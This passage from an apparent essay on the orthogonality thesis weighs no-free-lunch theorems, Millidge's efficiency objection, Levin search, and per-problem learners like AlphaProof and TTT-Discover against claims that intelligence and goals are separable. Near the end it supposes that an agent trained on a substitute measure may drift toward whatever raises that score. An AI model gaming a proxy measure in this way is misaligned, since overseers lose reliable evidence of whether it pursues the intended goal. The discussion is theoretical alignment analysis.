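| 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| 3 only | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

If all eight arrangements are equally likely, the content of box 1 gives no information about the other two, so no rule for using it can help. For the same reason, averaged over all landscapes, an algorithm that always moves uphill finds the highest point no faster than one that always moves downhill.

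Now suppose that coins do lie close together, and the arrangements "2 only" and "1 and 3" never occur. Over the remaining six, the neighbour rule finds seven coins and the opposite rule finds five. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if shuffling the values of any problem always gives a problem in the set. The clustered set does not meet this condition, because it includes coins in boxes 1 and 2 but not in boxes 1 and 3. Igel and Toussaint argue that practical classes of problems are also unlikely to meet it.

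*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the no free lunch theorems absurd for any real situation. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

The theorem also leaves out much of what a modern system does. It counts the different points an algorithm tries but not the computing time. It treats each problem as a black box, and Wolpert and Macready exclude methods that use the cost structure of partial solutions. AlphaProof can read the statement it has to prove, which gives it information before its first attempt.

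It would be too quick to dismiss the theorem, however. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm. If P(f) is the probability of meeting problem *f*, the expected performance of algorithm *a* is

Σ_f P(f) · score(a, f)

An algorithm gets a high value only if it does well on the problems that are likely to come up. In a world with only the two arrangements that clustering excludes, the opposite rule would win three coins to one, although that world has even more structure.

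Wolpert extends the point to learning. Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods, tests each method on data held back from training and picks the best, while anti-cross-validation picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two perform equally well. No scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but preferring cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that Wolpert says no one has stated formally.

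Per-problem learning relies on a similar assumption, because training on variants helps only if what works on them also tends to work on the target. A system that relearns its heuristics still needs a learning rule that suits the world. That may be much easier to achieve than finding heuristics that do, since a rule like "practise on similar problems" suits far more problems than any one set of heuristics does.

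### What it costs to keep every goal available

*Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023) objects to the single-system claim on more practical grounds. Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where developers could build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a finished system can switch between goals. Runtime orthogonality is easy for a planner with a separate world model and reward function. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, so developers usually train a policy or value function instead, which is called amortised optimisation. A policy trained for reward A may be very bad at earning reward B.

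The world model can become specialized too. A network that learns only from rewards gets no training signal to record facts that don't affect the reward, and it can't recover them when a new goal makes them relevant. A system that is ready for every goal has to store far more. In a world with a million states, storing an estimate for every pair of state and goal state takes a trillion numbers, instead of a million for a single goal.

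Millidge therefore expects real systems to fall between full generality and full specialization, and thinks the important unknown is how steeply the need for storage and computation rises with generality. He calls this a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, but his argument doesn't need the theorem because it rests on storage and computation requirements, which the theorem ignores.

Several readers replied that the orthogonality thesis had always been about design. One pointed out that it says intelligence and goals *need not* be tied together, so they could still be tied together in most systems. Millidge agreed that his topic needed another name and suggested "well factoredness". Another reader thought that only a very weak form of orthogonality is necessary for dangerously misaligned AI to be the default outcome. These replies support the claim that intelligence and goals can be separated,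 but they don't refute the point about efficiency.

Another reply was that large pretrained models can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data, which covers most goals that people have. Such a model has already used a lot of compute in pretraining to become general, and it can switch goals when a user changes the prompt. It may be much worse at goals unlike anything in its data.

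### Moving the generality into the learning rule

Millidge compares systems that have finished learning. A system that keeps learning can discard the heuristics for its old goal and build new ones. When the goal moves, the corridor agent can reset its table to zeros and learn again with the same update rule, which works for every goal even though each table is specific to one.

Computer science has an extreme version of this idea. Leonid Levin described a universal search method in 1973, and Levin recalls that it was optimal up to a constant factor for any search problem. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works. The method runs every possible program at once and checks whatever each one outputs. A program that is *l* bits long gets a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, so short programs run faster than long ones. If some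 program *p* solves the problem, then

total time ≤ 2^l × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

Levin search has no heuristics for any goal, apart from a preference for short programs, and requires only a fast way to check answers. But its constant factor is enormous. If a 20-bit program could solve a problem and check the answer in one second, Levin search might take 12 days. It might take 34 years if the program were 30 bits long, and about 4 × 10²² years if it were 100 bits long.

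Hutter designed a method that avoids the large multiplying factor by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast. It eventually takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof. However, it adds a huge fixed delay, which roughly doubles with each extra bit in the length of the proof. Hutter calls the bounds on these overheads "tremendous". Both methods are fully general, but almost useless without some guide to which programs are worth trying.

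Learning can guide the search. Ray Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* describes a plan for a learning machine that would start with a good learning algorithm and little knowledge of particular problems. It would solve very simple problems first and use the solutions to decide which programs to try next. Schmidhuber (2004) developed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which extends Levin's search to a series of tasks. It starts with a probability for each program, reuses earlier solutions where they help, and can search for better ways to reuse them.

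Suppose experience raises the probability of the right 30-bit program from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The search then takes about 17 minutes instead of 34 years. But probabilities add up to 1, so at most a thousand programs can have a probability that high at once. A system with fixed heuristics has to favour the same programs for every goal, while a system that relearns can favour different ones for each goal. This is the best reason to think that generality could come from the learning.

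The system still needs information about which candidates its new heuristics should favour. AlphaProof gets it from variants of the problem that it has solved, and TTT-Discover gets it from the scores of its own attempts. A failed program gives Levin search no information beyond the fact that it failed.

### A new problem or a new objective?

Existing systems test this idea only indirectly, because each keeps the same goal across problems. AlphaProof specializes in a new theorem each time, but its objective is always a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, as it was in ordinary training. Its results show that a system can build new heuristics for a new problem when the goal stays the same, though the gains varied widely between subjects. The hidden rule also changes with every ARC puzzle, but the adapter's task is always to predict the missing grid.

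TTT-Discover comes much closer to changing the objective, because its reward can be a kernel's speed in one run and a mathematical bound in the next. It set new records under several such rewards with mostly the same training settings, which is evidence that one learning rule can serve different objectives.

This evidence is limited in three ways. Every reward was a number a program could compute, and every solution came from code the model wrote, so the objectives drew on one broad skill. Much of the generality also predated the training, since the frozen model already did well on the mathematical problems. Finally, a reward for a single run is not a final goal in Bostrom's sense. TTT-Discover optimises a score for 50 steps and stops, whereas an agent with a final goal would have to decide for itself what to learn and when.

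Whether a task counts as a new problem or a new objective depends partly on how people write it down. "Find a step function that proves a bound below 0.3808" is a new objective for TTT-Discover. A mathematician could also state it in Lean as the theorem that such a function exists, which would make it one more problem under AlphaProof's usual goal. A prover could in principle serve any objective that people can state formally, but no one knows how to write a goal like "make this city a better place to live" as a theorem. Stating an objective as a theorem would also give up the graded score.

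### What relearning needs

The methods that relearn for each problem have four requirements in common.

| Requirement | What happens without it | A goal that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| A way to check success | The system learns from an unreliable substitute | Improving people's lives over the next century |
| Partial successes or solvable variants | Every attempt fails, and there is nothing to learn from | Guessing a random password |
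| Useful starting weights | The system solves too few attempts to begin learning | A task unlike anything in its training data |
| Time before acting | The system has to use the heuristics it already has | Responding to a sudden emergency |

The password is a needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which one answer scores 1 and all others score 0. With a million possible answers, any search method that never repeats a guess needs about 500,000 guesses on average. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) replaces the no-free-lunch average with one that gives more weight to problems a short program can describe, and shows that needle-in-a-haystack problems still matter. Some algorithms do better than others under this weighting, but the average number of guesses still grows in proportion to the number of possible answers.

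A needle-in-a-haystack goal, in which every answer but one scores zero, is simple to describe. Specifying which of a million answers is right takes only about 20 bits, and a short program can supply the zeros. A goal can therefore be easy to state but hard to pursue, because it gives the system nothing to learn from. Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result, because its constant may be as small as 2^(−100).

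Practicing on variants can't help find a truly random password, because other passwords give no information about this one. Related theorems share methods of proof, so practicing on them can help AlphaProof succeed even though, like a password guesser, it gets only a yes-or-no check.

Useful starting weights are harder to define in advance. LADDER's test-time training depended on earlier training that people had chosen with integrals in mind. A learning rule may apply equally to any goal, but its starting weights make some goals easier to learn than others.

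The time relearning takes is a problem mainly when a goal has a deadline or the system has competitors. A rival that already had suitable heuristics could have solved the Olympiad problems long before AlphaProof finished training.

### Do hard goals count against the thesis?

None of these gaps refutes the possibility claim. A capable agent can have a goal that it can't retrain for, because its heuristics may come from elsewhere, such as its designers or its earlier training. People often pursue goals without a reliable way to check the results. On Armstrong's version, trying and failing to guess a password doesn't make an agent less intelligent.

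The password example doesn't refute the efficiency claim either, since the password would be just as hard to guess for someone the aliens had paid to guess it. This is the main weakness of the objection from heuristics. An agent needs heuristics for making paperclips to make them efficiently, whether it values paperclips or only wants the money. The difficulty comes from the task, and the efficiency claim already allows for it.

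Goals without a reliable check are a more serious problem for this claim. Suppose two goals are equally achievable, but sensors can measure success at only one of them. An agent with the measurable goal can keep retraining on its own results, while an agent with the other goal has to train on a substitute measure and may drift towards whatever raises that score. The story about the aliens leaves out this problem, because anyone who pays for a result must already have a way to measure it.

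According to Arbital, Christiano similarly thinks there is a significant probability that only some achievable goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited resources. One possible reason is that retraining inside the system can be properly supervised only for goals that depend directly on its sensory data. He regards such a limit as bad news because goals that are good for people might not be stable. If he is right, the efficiency claim is false, and the possibility claim may need more exceptions than Armstrong allows.

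The single-system claim is the most open to objection, because a system that has to relearn can't pursue every goal efficiently if some goals give it nothing to learn from. It would be better to restrict the claim to goals that meet the four requirements, where the case for it is strong. Many skills are useful for almost any goal. Arbital argues that an agent can do science well without valuing it for its own sake, as long as it understands that the results will be useful later. Only some of the agent's heuristics would then need to change with the goal. ThetaEvolve's circle-packing model provides a small example of a skill that carries over.

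Relearning also takes a smaller share of an agent's compute if the agent keeps one goal for a long time. If it uses 5% of its total compute to build heuristics for that goal and nothing else slows it down, it meets Yudkowsky's 95% standard. The share is much larger for a system that gets a new goal every day. Most of the compute AlphaProof uses to train for one theorem would be wasted if the next task were unrelated.

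The best argument against the restricted claim is that the loss of efficiency might be permanent. Christiano suggests that there may be no way to direct generic behaviour towards an arbitrary goal, because at some level of organisation the behaviour itself has to reflect the goal. A drug company can't become a film studio by replacing its mission statement, since its laboratories, staff and routines all suit the old purpose. If large systems are like this, a new goal would mean rebuilding much of the system, and more complex goals would always be slightly less efficient to pursue. The experiments on per-problem learning can't rule this out, because they adapt a model to a narrow task for a few hours or days, and the changes are usually small compared with what the model has already learned.

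Even if an efficient agent could exist for nearly every goal, developers would find it much easier to build one for some goals than for others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong's wording encourages readers to go from "few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible" to "all combinations are about equally likely". The four requirements suggest that the combinations are far from equally likely. Training works best for goals such as faster code, where checks are quick and use few resources and many partial successes are possible. These are the goals for which developers have built per-problem learners so far.
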